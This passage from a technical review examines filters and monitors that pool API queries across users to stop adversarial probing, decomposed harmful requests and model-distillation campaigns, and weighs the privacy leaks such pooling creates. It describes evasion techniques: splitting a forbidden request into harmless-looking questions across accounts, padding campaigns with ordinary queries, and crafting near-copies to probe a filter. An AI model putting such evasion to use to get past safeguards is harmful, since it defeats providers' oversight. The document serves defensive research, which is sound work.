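A provider can reduce false matches by requiring more hashes in common, but then more attack queries will get through. Li and colleagues measured this trade-off when they let attackers make larger changes to the final picture, which makes the queries less alike. At one such setting, with a threshold of 25 shared hashes, Blacklight detected 55% of HSJA attacks and 75% of Boundary attacks. Lowering the threshold to 15 raised detection to 80% and 100%, but it also raised the share of innocent CIFAR-10 images that Blacklight flagged from practically zero to 0.74%, which would mean 7,400 refusals per million innocent queries.

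Hooda and colleagues showed mathematically why this trade-off arises. In their simplest model, a picture is a single number, and the filter rounds it to the nearest whole number and flags a query that rounds to the same value as an earlier one. Each innocent picture belongs near its own whole number but sometimes strays into a neighbour's range, which causes a false match. The attacker takes a picture and adds random noise with standard deviation *β*. If the false positive rate is *F*, the detection rate can be no higher than

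1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5 / *β*)) × (1 − *F*),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below *z*. The first bracket is the chance that the noise is larger than 0.5 in either direction, which is enough to push a number from the middle of its range into another.

If *β* is 0.25, the noise exceeds 0.5 only 4.6% of the time, and with a false positive rate of 1%, the filter can detect at most 95.5% of attack queries. At the same false positive rate, the limit falls to 68.6% if *β* is 0.5 and to 38.9% if *β* is 1. Accepting more false matches helps little, since raising the false positive rate to 10% when *β* is 0.5 increases the limit only from 68.6% to 71.4%.

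The formula barely constrains detection for real pictures, because with thousands of pixels it allows a detection rate of almost 100%. Hooda and colleagues therefore also considered a filter that converts pictures into features and flags two queries whose features are closer than some threshold. Increasing the threshold catches noisier copies but also flags more pairs of different pictures. The severity of this trade-off depends on how much noise the attacker adds, the typical distance between innocent pictures, and how unevenly the conversion stretches distances. Near-copies would be easier to distinguish from different pictures if the conversion stretched only the distances between different pictures.

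They checked this on up to a million images with Blacklight and another filter, PIHA, which blurs each picture and compares patterns in its colours. For both filters, every gain in detection brought more false matches, and noisier queries made the trade-off worse. But noisier queries also gave Hooda and colleagues worse estimates of which change to a picture would do the most damage. An attacker who avoids the filter by sending less similar queries therefore learns less from each answer.

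### Using the model's answers to spot innocent sequences

In June 2026, Lee and colleagues proposed easing the trade-off by looking at the model's answers as well as the queries. An image classifier usually gives each label a probability, known as a soft label, such as 90% for "dog" and 6% for "wolf". An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the probabilities tend to drift as the attack proceeds. Lee and colleagues expected the probabilities for stills from a fixed camera to fluctuate without a pattern.

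Their filter works in two phases. It begins by collecting similar queries into groups, using a method much like Blacklight's but with coarser rounding and extra randomness. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the filter takes the label that the model gave to the first one and lists the probability of that label for every query in the group. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard check for whether earlier values in a sequence help to predict later ones. The test statistic is

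*n*(*n* + 2) × Σ *r*ₖ² / (*n* − *k*),

where *n* is the length of the sequence, *r*ₖ is the correlation between values *k* places apart, and the sum runs over the chosen values of *k*. The filter reports an attack if an unpatterned sequence would give such a high statistic less than 2.5% of the time.

Suppose the probability of "dog" falls by the same amount with each query, and the test compares only neighbouring values. After five queries, *r*₁ is 0.4 and the statistic is 5 × 7 × 0.16 / 4 = 1.4. An unpatterned sequence would produce a statistic at least this large about 24% of the time, so five queries are too few to show the pattern. After 15 queries, *r*₁ is 0.8 and the statistic is 15 × 17 × 0.64 / 14 ≈ 11.7, which would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand.

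In the test with camera stills, the two-phase filter flagged all of the attack sequences and none of the 100 innocent sequences at either image size. When Lee and colleagues adjusted Blacklight's settings for the best overall accuracy, it no longer flagged any camera sequences, but it caught only 53 of 100 attack sequences on small images and 41 on large ones, the trade-off Hooda and colleagues described.

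In another test, Lee and colleagues hid attack queries among thousands of ordinary pictures and camera stills. On the larger images, 42% of the queries that Blacklight flagged were innocent, compared with 6% for the two-phase filter. They call these figures false positive rates, but they are shares of the flagged queries, not of the innocent ones. They also shuffled the stills, which would remove any natural drift. Unshuffled stills of a sunset might well show the steady change that the filter is designed to detect.

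The two-phase filter acts more slowly than Blacklight. It needed about 20 queries on average to identify an attack on small images and 45 on large ones. The provider also has to store both the model's answers and data about the queries. But two strangers who upload the same photograph no longer trigger the filter, because two queries are too few to test. Even 500 copies of a popular picture should not trigger it, since the model gives each copy the same probability and there is no drift to detect.

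## How a refusal reveals another user's query

In 2023, Debenedetti and colleagues showed how an attacker could use Blacklight's refusals to find out whether another user had sent a particular picture. Their paper also describes leaks from other parts of an AI system, such as the software that removes duplicates from training data, but those reveal what a model was trained on rather than what customers send to the finished model.

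### The attack

The snooper is an ordinary customer who can send any query and see the result. Debenedetti and colleagues assume the snooper also knows which filter the provider uses and how it works, because such details tend not to stay secret and providers often choose from a few standard tools. To attack Blacklight, the snooper only needs to know that the service refuses near-copies.

The snooper tests a picture *x* by sending it once. Let *S* be the set of fingerprints in the table, and let *r*(*x*, *S*) be 1 if the fingerprint of *x* shares more than 25 codes with at least one of them, and 0 otherwise. The service refuses *x* when *r*(*x*, *S*) = 1. If another customer has sent *x* since the provider last cleared the table, the result is 1, because identical pictures get identical fingerprints. If nobody has, the result is 1 only when a different picture matches.

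Debenedetti and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They sent 1,000 images as simulated customers and held back another 1,000. They then sent all 2,000 as the snooper. Blacklight refused every image that a simulated customer had sent and none of the others. They had built the system themselves from public data, so the test shows how the published design behaves, but not whether any commercial service leaks in this way.

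The true positive rate is perfect by design, because a copy always matches the original. The false positive rate depends on how often unrelated pictures match, which is also how often the filter wrongly refuses honest customers who send a new picture. A provider that reduces wrongful refusals therefore makes the snooper's test more accurate.

### Each test changes the table

The snooper gets only one useful test of each picture, because Blacklight stores the snooper's query too and will refuse a second attempt whatever other customers have done. If the service answers the first attempt, the snooper learns that nobody has sent the picture since the last clearing. But the service will then refuse anyone who sends it before the next clearing, including the customer the snooper is watching. If two snoopers test the same picture, the second may mistake the first for a real customer.

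The provider clears the table every day or two, so a refusal can only reveal queries made since the last clearing. A snooper would learn the most by testing a picture just before a clearing, when the table covers the longest period. They could find out when the table is cleared by resending an unrelated picture until the service accepts it again.

A snooper could probably get around the limit of one test. Debenedetti and colleagues attacked software that removes duplicates from training data by making many altered copies of a target picture, each of which counted as a duplicate of the target but not of the other copies. The same arithmetic applies to Blacklight. Suppose each copy replaces a different random 40% of the target's windows, the short runs of pixels from which Blacklight computes its codes. A copy then shares about 0.6 × 50 = 30 codes with the target, which is above the threshold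 of 25. Two copies have only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the windows in common, so they share about 18 codes and usually don't match each other. A snooper who sent a different copy every hour could learn roughly when somebody else sent the target. This result is calculated rather than measured, and chance variation in the number of shared codes would cause some errors.

### How much a refusal proves

Finding no false positives among 1,000 images is compatible with a false positive rate of nearly 0.3%. If the true rate is *F*, the probability of seeing none is (1 − *F*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *F* is 0.3%.

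Even such a low rate matters when the snooper is unlikely to be right in the first place. In the experiment, half of the images really had been sent. Suppose instead that a snooper tests 10,000 pictures, of which other customers have sent only one. With a false positive rate of 0.3%, the filter refuses that picture and about 30 others, so each refusal has only about a 3% chance of being a real match. In general, if a share *p* of the candidates really were sent and the filter catches all of them, the probability that a refused picture was sent is

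*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *F*).

The table gives this probability for three false positive rates.

| Share of candidates really sent | *F* = 0.001% | *F* = 0.3% | *F* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | over 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| 1 in 20 | over 99.9% | 94.6% | 84.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90.9% | 3.2% | 1.0% |

Which column applies to a real service depends on the kind of pictures it receives and how many are in the filter's table. In Li and colleagues' tests, the false-match rate was practically zero for CIFAR-10 images but 0.37% for ImageNet photographs. A larger table also makes an accidental match more likely for each new picture. If two unrelated pictures match with probability one in 100 million, 0.001% of new queries would falsely match something in a table of 1,000 pictures, and about 1% would in a table of a million. The simulated customers had sent only 1,000 images, so the experiment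 can't show how accurate the attack would be against a busy service.

The attack works best when the snooper already knows a good deal about the query. Suppose a company has shortlisted 20 very different photographs for an advertisement, and a rival with a copy of the shortlist knows that the company has sent one of them to an image-labelling service. The rival can submit all 20, and with a false positive rate of 0.3%, there is about a 95% chance that the service refuses only the right one. A snooper who knows only that the advertisement shows a car has too many possible photographs to try. The snooper also cannot work towards an unknown picture by trial and error, as an attacker does in adversarial probing, because the service gives no sign that a guess is getting closer until it is nearly a copy.

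### An older leak in cloud storage

Thirteen years earlier, *Side Channels in Cloud Services* (Harnik, Pinkas and Shulman-Peleg, 2010) had warned of a similar leak in online file storage. If a thousand customers upload the same film, the storage company can save space by keeping a single copy, a practice called deduplication. It can also save bandwidth by checking for a copy before the upload. The customer's software first sends a hash, a short code computed from the file, and the server requests the file itself only if it has no file with that hash. If the server doesn't request the file, the customer learns that somebody has already stored it.

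*Definitions for Plaintext-Existence Hiding in Cloud Storage* (Boyd, Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes how a snooper could learn part of a private document from which files a storage server asks her to upload. Eve knows that Alice has stored her employment contract with the same storage company, and she knows the standard wording of such contracts but not Alice's salary. She makes one version of the contract for each possible salary and tries to upload them all. The server already has the version with the right figure, so it doesn't request that one, and Eve learns the salary. If the employer uses a fixed pay scale, there may be only a few versions to try.

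Boyd and colleagues turned this into a formal game in which the company stores one of *N* files and the snooper must say which. If the snooper succeeds with probability *P*, the score is

*N* / (*N* − 1) × (*P* − 1 / *N*),

which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a snooper who is always right. With 20 possible salaries, for example, a snooper who is right 62% of the time scores 20/19 × (0.62 − 0.05) = 0.6. They proved that if a service's rule for requesting files conceals whether any single file is in storage, it also conceals which of *N* files is there. A provider can therefore protect Alice's salary by solving the simpler problem.

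The salary attack would not work well against Blacklight, even if Alice had uploaded a picture of her contract. Storage servers match only identical files, while Blacklight also matches near-copies. Two images of a contract that differ only in a few digits share nearly all their windows, so Blacklight would treat every version as a match. Eve could learn that somebody had uploaded the contract, even without an exact copy, but she could not learn the salary.

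The storage leak could also have worse consequences. *Proofs of Ownership in Remote Storage Systems* (Halevi, Harnik and colleagues, 2011) identified attacks in which someone who knew only a little about another user's file, such as its hash, could obtain the file. Blacklight, by contrast, never gives a snooper another user's picture or the model's answer to it.

A storage company can stop the leak and still deduplicate by accepting every upload in full and discarding the extra copies afterwards. This uses more bandwidth, but the customer can't tell whether the file was already there. *Side channels in deduplication* (Armknecht, Boyd and colleagues, 2016) proves a limit on how much efficiency a company can keep while hiding this information. The equivalent for a query filter would be to answer every query, but then the attack it is meant to stop would succeed.

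### Model extraction detectors and text detectors

Debenedetti and colleagues argue that model extraction detectors would leak in the same way if a provider applied them to all users' queries together. They didn't test this, and at the time they knew of no extraction detector that pooled queries across users. How much a detector would leak depends on its design. With PRADA, a snooper would learn little about any one picture, because a single query barely changes the pattern of distances in a large store of queries.

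Chen and colleagues' nearest-neighbour detector would leak more if users shared a store. In an example with the same settings as before, three neighbours and a threshold of 1, every unrelated picture is at a distance of 10, and a snooper sends the same picture several times.

| Snooper's copy | Average distance if nobody else sent it | Average distance if one other person did |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 6.7 |
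| Second | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Third | 3.3 | 0 (flagged) |
| Fourth | 0 (flagged) | – |

If the alarm goes off on the snooper's third copy instead of the fourth, somebody else has sent the picture. The snooper could learn the normal count beforehand by sending a picture that nobody else has. In practice, each test would get one of the snooper's accounts banned, and a random delay before the ban would make the exact count hard to observe.

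The leak is more direct in a tool for recognising AI-written text. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) proposed that a language model's provider should store every output the model produces for any user. A teacher who suspects that a student's essay came from the model could submit it to the provider, which would search for a stored output with a similar meaning. In one version, the detector turns each text into a list of numbers and measures the angle between the lists. If the similarity of the closest match is above a threshold, the provider reports that the model wrote the text.

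Debenedetti and colleagues point out that a snooper could use this tool to learn whether the model had produced a certain text for somebody else. Blacklight leaks information as a side effect of stopping attacks, but this tool is designed to report whether a text is in the store. The snooper tests the model's outputs rather than its users' queries, but an output often repeats private details from the query. For example, if someone asks a model to improve a letter about an illness, the improved letter will mention the illness too.

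The snooper would not need the exact wording, because Krishna and colleagues designed the detector to recognise paraphrases, such as essays that students reword with a second model. They tested it on two collections of 15 million outputs each, with thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts. It recognised 97.3% of paraphrased passages in the collection based on books and 80.4% in the one based on Wikipedia. It needed about 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) to work well and recognised fewer than a quarter of 20-token paraphrases. A snooper would therefore have to guess the content of a whole paragraph, but could test as many guesses as the provider allowed, because the store holds the model's outputs and checking a text does not add it.

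The 1% false positive rate would limit what a snooper could learn from a long list of guesses. If the model had produced one in 10,000 of the guessed texts, a positive result would have only about a 1% chance of being right. Famous texts are also a problem, because once a model has recited the Gettysburg Address from memory for one user, the detector will attribute the speech to the model.

Krishna and colleagues acknowledged the risk to privacy and suggested several precautions. The provider could offer the tool only to trusted people such as teachers, limit the number of requests from each internet address, and discourage users from typing sensitive information into the model. It could also remove private details or use differential privacy, which adds randomness to limit the influence of any one record. They also suggested returning only a yes or no instead of the matching text. This would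 stop a snooper from reading stored outputs, but the snooper could still use the answer to confirm a guess.

### Related work since 2023

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the Blacklight experiment, or a similar test of a cross-user filter in commercial use. The closest work on real services is on prompt caching. When a language model reads a prompt, the provider can save the intermediate calculations and reuse them for a later prompt that begins with the same words, which makes the second response faster. If customers share the cache, a fast response suggests that another customer recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

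Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for this leak in September and October 2024. One account, acting as the victim, sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second, unconnected account then sent a prompt with the same first 95%, and the researchers timed the response. They compared 250 of these times with 250 for entirely new prompts. At seven providers, including OpenAI, the matching prompts got significantly faster responses, which meant all customers shared a cache. At OpenAI, this affected a model that turns text into lists of numbers, but not the chat model they tested.

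A fast response is weaker evidence than a refusal, because response times also vary with network delays and server load. But Gu and colleagues found the leak in services that people were paying to use, and a snooper would need to guess only the beginning of a prompt. After they notified the providers, at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing the cache between organisations. Separate caches save less computation than a shared one, but they don't make the service easier to attack. Separating a query filter's stores, however, would let attackers spread their queries over many accounts again.

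Separate caches may not protect customers who reach a model through an intermediary. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) asks whether OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many AI providers, undoes the separation by sending different customers' requests under its own credentials. A provider that keeps one cache per account might then treat those customers as one. The same question applies to other services that relay requests.

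Researchers have meanwhile continued to design filters that pool all users' queries. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) proposed one for language models, meant to stop attackers who split a forbidden request into several harmless-looking questions and send them from different accounts. In one of their examples, someone who wants to burn down a house for the insurance money asks separately about overloaded circuits and outdated wiring. TwinGate uses a neural network to turn each question into a list of numbers, and the network is trained to give similar lists to questions that serve the same harmful goal. The filter refuses a new question if its list is close enough to the list for just one earlier question from any user. Requiring more matches would leak less about any one earlier question, but in their tests it reduced the share of attacks caught from 77% to 73% with two matches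 and 51% with three.

TwinGate would leak differently from Blacklight. Before it looks for a harmful goal, it checks whether somebody has already asked nearly the same question, and if so it repeats the earlier decision. A snooper who resends an ordinary question that TwinGate allowed before will get an answer, as they would if nobody had asked it. But a snooper could ask about outdated wiring to find out whether someone else had asked about overloaded circuits. If TwinGate would normally allow the wiring question, a refusal suggests that a related question is already in the store. The snooper would learn about the topic of someone's question without guessing its wording.

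This follows from the published design, but no one seems to have tested it. Sun and colleagues considered attackers who try to evade TwinGate or make it refuse innocent requests, but they discuss privacy only in terms of how long the provider stores data. The snooper's results would be less certain than with Blacklight. TwinGate wrongly refuses up to about 0.2% of innocent requests. It also misses nearly a quarter of attacks, so an answer would not show that the store contained nothing related.

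### The conflict between privacy and Sybil resistance

Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that there is a "strong tension between security and privacy" in query filters. Filtering each user's queries separately protects privacy but can't resist Sybil attacks, while combining queries across users reveals information about those users. They don't give a formal proof, but readers can examine each premise of their argument separately.

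The case for pooling queries across users assumes that attackers can open many accounts without the provider discovering who controls them. Li and colleagues make the same assumption and cite studies of attackers who do this on other online services. The low price of fake phone confirmations also supports it. A provider that reliably verified every customer's identity could treat one person's accounts as a single account and would have less need to compare strangers' queries. Verification would also take some privacy from customers, but they would lose it to the provider rather than to each other.

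The argument also assumes that the provider must look at more than one query to recognise an attack. If it could identify each malicious query on its own, it would not need to store queries or pool them across users, however many accounts an attacker had. Attempts to do this for adversarial images have a poor record. It may be more practical for malware, where MalProtect relied heavily on a score that doesn't use other customers' queries. The text of a question about old wiring may not show whether an arsonist or an electrician wrote it.

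If both assumptions hold, a filter has to let one account's queries affect what happens to another's, because an attacker can spread queries over so many accounts that no single account's history contains enough to compare. This is the strongest part of the argument, but it shows only that pooling is necessary. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks across Unlinkable Identities*, found that even a filter with access to every user's requests can fail to stop attackers who split up a forbidden task, unless it also refuses too many innocent requests. They concluded that providers need something more, such as a reliable way to link accounts or a cost for opening new ones. A provider could therefore pool its customers' queries, expose those queries to snooping and still not stop the attack.

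If another user's query can change the response a snooper receives, the response can in principle reveal something about that query. How much it reveals depends on how strongly any one query affects the response and whether the snooper can see the effect. Blacklight is an extreme case because a single earlier query can trigger an immediate refusal. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a filter could instead refuse only after a random number of similar queries, but they didn't test whether this would protect users or how many more attacks would succeed.

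## Finding distillation campaigns from the pooled content of queries

A distillation campaign may evade both Blacklight, which detects near-copies, and TwinGate, which detects harmful goals. But if a company is copying a model's skill at mathematics, for example, the provider may notice that an unusual number of accounts are asking about mathematics. Researchers have looked for such patterns by comparing accounts with one another and by comparing whole streams of traffic with earlier traffic.

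### Comparing accounts in pairs

FDINet, the extraction detector from Yao and colleagues, can look for collusion because the provider can see inside its own model. A classifier processes a picture in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers that describes the picture. For every label, the provider chooses some typical training pictures, called anchors. If the model labels a customer's picture "dog", FDINet measures how far the picture is from each dog anchor at five of the layers:

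*I* = ‖*F*(*x*) − *F*(*a*)‖,

where *F*(*x*) is a layer's output for the customer's picture and *F*(*a*) is its output for the anchor. With 100 anchors per label, each query produces 500 distances. Extraction queries tend to lie further from the anchors than ordinary photographs do, and queries from the same attack method tend to produce similar distances.

To decide whether two accounts are colluding, FDINet applies a standard test for a difference between two averages:

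*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / (*s* × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)),

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the accounts' average distances, *s* is the typical spread of the distances, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of queries. If a difference this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, FDINet treats the accounts as unrelated. Otherwise it treats them as colluding.

Using the test this way is risky because FDINet treats a failure to find a difference as evidence of collusion. Suppose two unrelated accounts have averages of 10.0 and 10.2, with a spread of 2. After 100 queries each, *t* is 0.7, which chance would produce about half the time, so FDINet would link them. After 50,000 queries each, the number in the FDINet simulation, *t* is 15.8 and the difference is obvious. To save time, Yao and colleagues also set aside the accounts that looked innocent before comparing the rest, which prevents FDINet from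 linking honest customers who happen to send similar photographs.

FDINet had trouble distinguishing Knockoff from ActiveThief, another extraction attack, because both took their photographs from the same collection. It can therefore link accounts that have different owners but use the same source of photographs. The reported accuracy of over 91% doesn't show how often this would happen to innocent people, since its formula appears to count only pairs in which both accounts collude. The number of comparisons also grows roughly with the square of the number of accounts, from 4,950 pairs for 100 accounts to about 5 billion for 100,000.

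### Comparing a stretch of traffic with the past

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks in Large Language Model API Traffic*, test whether a window of 1,500 queries differs from past traffic as a whole, without comparing accounts. The queries may come from one account or from all users.

A sentence encoder first turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two queries is then

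*k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−*d*² / 2*σ*²),

where *d* is the distance between their lists and *σ* sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. It is 1 for identical queries and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The detector combines these similarities into a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = (average *k* within the window) + (average *k* within a past sample) − 2 × (average *k* between the two).

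Suppose the average similarity is 0.3 between ordinary queries, 0.6 between a campaign's maths questions, and 0.25 between a campaign question and an ordinary query. A window containing only the campaign scores 0.6 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.4. An ordinary window scores about 0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.

Mixing in ordinary queries weakens this signal quickly, because the statistic is a squared distance. If the campaign sends a fraction *ρ* of the queries in the window, the score falls to *ρ*² times its full value. At 10%, the 0.4 in the example becomes 0.004, and at 5% it becomes 0.001.

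Liu and colleagues set the threshold without any examples of attacks. They compared 1,000 pairs of samples from past innocent traffic and chose the score that 95% of the pairs stayed below. Comparing each new window with one past sample should therefore produce false positives 5% of the time, and the measured rate was 5.3%. The detector averages each window's score over 20 past samples, which smooths out chance variation and reduced the rate to 0.3%.

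Across 14 pairings of attack queries with ordinary ones, the detector caught every window in which the attack made up at least a quarter of the traffic. It caught 93.7% of windows when the attack's share was 10%, and 59.0% when it was 5%. Versions of PRADA and SEAT that Liu and colleagues adapted to text caught only 25% and 65%, respectively, at a 10% share, with more false alarms. The detector needed large windows. On five of the pairings, detection at a 5% share rose from 1.2% with 100 queries per window to 74.4% with 1,500.

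Detection rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the attack. The detector caught every window, even at a 5% share, when the attacker wrapped each question in a fixed template. When the attack used Wikipedia text against a service that answers questions about short passages, the detector caught 4% of windows at a 5% share and 61% at a 10% share.

The low false alarm rate also depends on unusually steady traffic. In each experiment, the innocent queries came from a single collection, such as film reviews or medical questions, and both the past samples and the new windows were random draws from it. Real customers' interests change from week to week. When Khilar ran the MMD test on real conversations, with a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms, the false alarm rate was 11.6% and the test caught 60% of undisguised maths campaigns. An alarm from this test also doesn't identify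 the accounts responsible.

### A monitor for accounts that move together

In October 2026, Khilar, an independent researcher, published a monitor that tries to identify the accounts as well. Khilar assumes the provider has failed to link the accounts in any other way, so the monitor uses only the text of queries.

Khilar tested the monitor on WildChat, a public log of real conversations with ChatGPT. The log identifies users only by scrambled internet addresses, so Khilar treated each address as an account. Students sharing a university's address would therefore count as one account, and a person who switches networks would count as several. Khilar designed the monitor on about a million messages from 56 weeks, then fixed the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024.

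Khilar inserted artificial campaigns into these weeks, each replacing 50 real accounts with 50 of its own. Each campaign's accounts together sent about 1,640 queries a week, or 33 each, so no account stood out by volume. The main campaign sent problems from MetaMathQA, a large collection of machine-generated maths questions.

The monitor begins by building a profile of each account's subjects. A sentence encoder converts every query into a list of numbers, and a random rule turns that list into the direction of an arrow. The monitor lays the account's arrows end to end and records where they finish. If four queries on one subject all point north, they finish four steps north. If four unrelated queries point north, east, south and west, they finish where they started. In symbols, the result is

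*ρ* = Σ exp(−*i* *ω* · *φ*(*x*)), added up over the account's queries *x*,

where *φ*(*x*) is the encoder's list of numbers and *ω* is the random rule. Unrelated subjects can point the same way by coincidence, so the monitor repeats this with 300 different rules.

Some subjects are always popular, and an account shouldn't look suspicious for asking about them. The monitor therefore measures how far an account's result deviates from normal. It subtracts the result expected for the same number of queries drawn at random from the previous four weeks' traffic, and rescales the results so that ordinary variation is equally large in every direction.

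Next, the monitor compares the deviations of every pair of accounts and records the results in a table called the cross-account matrix. An entry is large when two accounts deviate in the same direction. A standard calculation finds the strongest pattern in the matrix and weights each account by how much it contributes to that pattern. The monitor then selects the smallest group of accounts that together hold half the total weight.

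This can go wrong because the diagonal of the matrix compares each account with itself. A user who asks only about chemistry homework deviates strongly from normal, and that user's diagonal entry can outweigh an entire campaign. Khilar solved the problem by "hollowing" the matrix, which means deleting the diagonal and scaling every account's deviation to the same length, so that only the directions matter.

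In a simplified example, each deviation consists of just two numbers. The last two columns show how strong a pattern each group creates, measured by the largest eigenvalue of its part of the matrix.

| Accounts | Deviation | Strength in the plain matrix | Strength after hollowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chemistry student | (0, 6) | 36 | 0 |
| Three colluding accounts | (2, 0) each | 12 | 2 |
| The same three, with half their queries ordinary | (1, 0) each | 3 | 2 |

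In the plain matrix, the strength is the number of accounts times the squared length of the deviation. The student scores 1 × 6² = 36 and the colluding accounts score 3 × 2² = 12, so the monitor picks the student. After hollowing, each colluding account matches two others, for a strength of 2, while the student matches none. Padding a campaign with ordinary queries shortens the deviations without changing their direction. With real queries, padding also adds noise, so hollowing helps less than the example suggests.

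Finally, the monitor scores the group it has picked. It measures how much more tightly the group's queries cluster than unrelated queries would, first by broad topic and then by close similarity. The score is the logarithm of the first figure minus the logarithm of the second. If the queries are 8 times as clustered by topic and twice as clustered by close similarity, the score is log 8 − log 2 ≈ 1.4. If colleagues are pasting almost the same text, both figures might be 8, and the score would be 0.

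The monitor detects a group of accounts moving together to a topic that is rare in ordinary traffic, whatever the reason. Khilar had expected its score to pick out machine-generated question sets, which cover a topic thoroughly without repeating themselves. But on the earlier weeks, it caught campaigns of human-written maths problems more often (94%) than machine-generated ones (79%).

The threshold is the level that only 1% of scores exceed when whole past weeks are scored in the same way. Real weeks preserve groups that cause false alarms, such as students with the same homework. Creating artificial weeks by shuffling queries between accounts would be easier, but it would break up these groups and make the threshold too low. A threshold also goes out of date. One that Khilar set on early weeks and never updated produced false alarms 12% of the time in later weeks instead of 1%.

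### Results on the 17 later weeks

On the 17 weeks not used in the design, the monitor caught 86% to 100% of undisguised campaigns. It caught padded campaigns, in which half of each account's queries were ordinary, only when it used the hollowed matrix.

| Accounts in each test | Matrix | False alarms | Undisguised campaigns caught | Padded campaigns caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 to 252 | Plain | 1.8% | 86% | 0% |
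| 64 to 252 | Hollowed | 1.9% | 100% | 50–57% |
| Same, with a second encoder | Plain | 1.3% | 86% | 0% |
| Same, with a second encoder | Hollowed | 0.3% | 100% | 89% |
| 260 to 469 | Plain | 1.0% | 90% | 0% |
| 260 to 469 | Hollowed | 0.5% | 100% | 96% |

These are good results for a monitor that sees only queries, and running a frozen design on new data makes them more believable. Khilar also published 184 predictions made before the experiments, of which 74 failed. But 17 weeks are too few to measure a false alarm rate near 1% precisely. Khilar points out that even 24 weeks without a false alarm would be compatible with a true rate of about 12%, since 0.88²⁴ is about 5%. One researcher also ran the tests on consumer chats, and business customers who send automated requests may behave quite differently.

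An alarm identifies only some of a campaign's accounts, so banning the flagged accounts would leave most of the campaign running. In the earlier weeks, 94% to 100% of the accounts flagged with the plain matrix were colluding, but they made up only 12% to 31% of the campaign, or roughly 6 to 16 of its 50 accounts.

Both Khilar's monitor and the MMD test depend on a history free of attacks. When attack queries made up 5% of Liu and colleagues' past samples, the MMD test caught almost no windows with the same share of attack traffic. Its false positive rate also rose from about 1% to 63%, because innocent windows differed from a history that contained attack queries. In Khilar's tests, a campaign already present while the monitor learned its threshold cut detection from 98% to 32% with the hollowed matrix and from 80% to 2% with the plain matrix. A longer history doesn't solve this, because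 the top 1% of past scores determine the threshold, and a campaign can raise it by contributing slightly more than 1% of the scores.

Khilar recommends keeping frozen copies of older data alongside data from recent weeks. The provider would then have to hold records derived from its customers' queries for longer.

### What the attacker gains

A campaign that escapes detection still fails if the attacker's model learns nothing from it. Khilar trained small language models on the questions and answers each campaign would have collected, then tested them on 400 problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school maths questions. The table shows how many percentage points one model gained over its starting score of 3.5%.

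| Queries | Undisguised campaign | Padded campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 3.9 |
| 3,000 | 10.4 | 7.6 |
| 10,000 | 15.9 | 12.1 |

Padding reduced the attacker's gain by between a quarter and a half, because the model learned no mathematics from the ordinary queries. Campaigns that escaped every version of the monitor gained even less. The best of them gained 4.4 points from 3,000 queries, 42% of what the undisguised campaign gained.

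Padding made no difference to a second model, which could already solve about a third of the problems. That model gained 9.8 points from just 100 queries and no more from 900, and it seems to have learned mainly how to present its answers. Companies that distil leading models start with far more capable models than either of these, so it is hard to say how much padding would hinder them. The evidence for the 42% figure is also thin, because it comes from one small model trained twice per campaign on answers from existing datasets, and 4.4 points is only about 18 problems.

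Even a quick alarm may come too late to prevent much of the copying. The monitor typically caught undisguised campaigns in their first week. By then, a campaign had sent 1,640 queries and its model had gained 8.8 points, more than half of what it would have gained from 10,000.

### When innocent users look like a campaign

The main obstacle for any monitor of this kind is that innocent users also act together. Khilar calls this the benign-coordination barrier. For a permitted false alarm rate *α*, the barrier is the score that the most distinctive innocent group exceeds in only a share *α* of weeks. The monitor can catch only campaigns that score above the barrier. For example, if innocent groups score above 3 in one week out of 100, a monitor that allows 1% false alarms will miss a campaign that scores 2.9.

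Khilar also proved a limit for the worst case, in which an innocent group sometimes behaves exactly as the campaign would. If such a group appears in a share *π* of weeks, no test can detect the campaign with a probability higher than

*α* / *π*.

Suppose *α* is 1% and *π* is 5%. In 1,000 weeks without a campaign, the innocent group appears in 50, and the monitor may raise at most 10 false alarms. It can therefore flag the group in at most 10 of those 50 weeks, or 20%. Since the campaign looks the same as the group, the monitor can catch the campaign at most 20% of the time. A better algorithm wouldn't raise that limit, so the provider would have to accept more false alarms or find other evidence.

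Innocent users coordinate more at some times than at others. Khilar divided the strength of the strongest pattern in real weeks by its strength after shuffling queries between accounts. The ratio was 1.14 in the earlier weeks, barely above chance, but 2.22 in the later ones. A provider would need to measure this ratio on its own traffic, and no provider appears to have published one.

Companies that test AI models are especially likely to cause false alarms because they send standard sets of questions in bulk. In the earlier weeks, innocent groups that ran the GSM8K questions from three or ten accounts set off the monitor in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as real distillation. In the later weeks, the hollowed version still flagged the three-account runs 34% of the time and the ten-account runs every time. Tests that covered many subjects rarely caused alarms.

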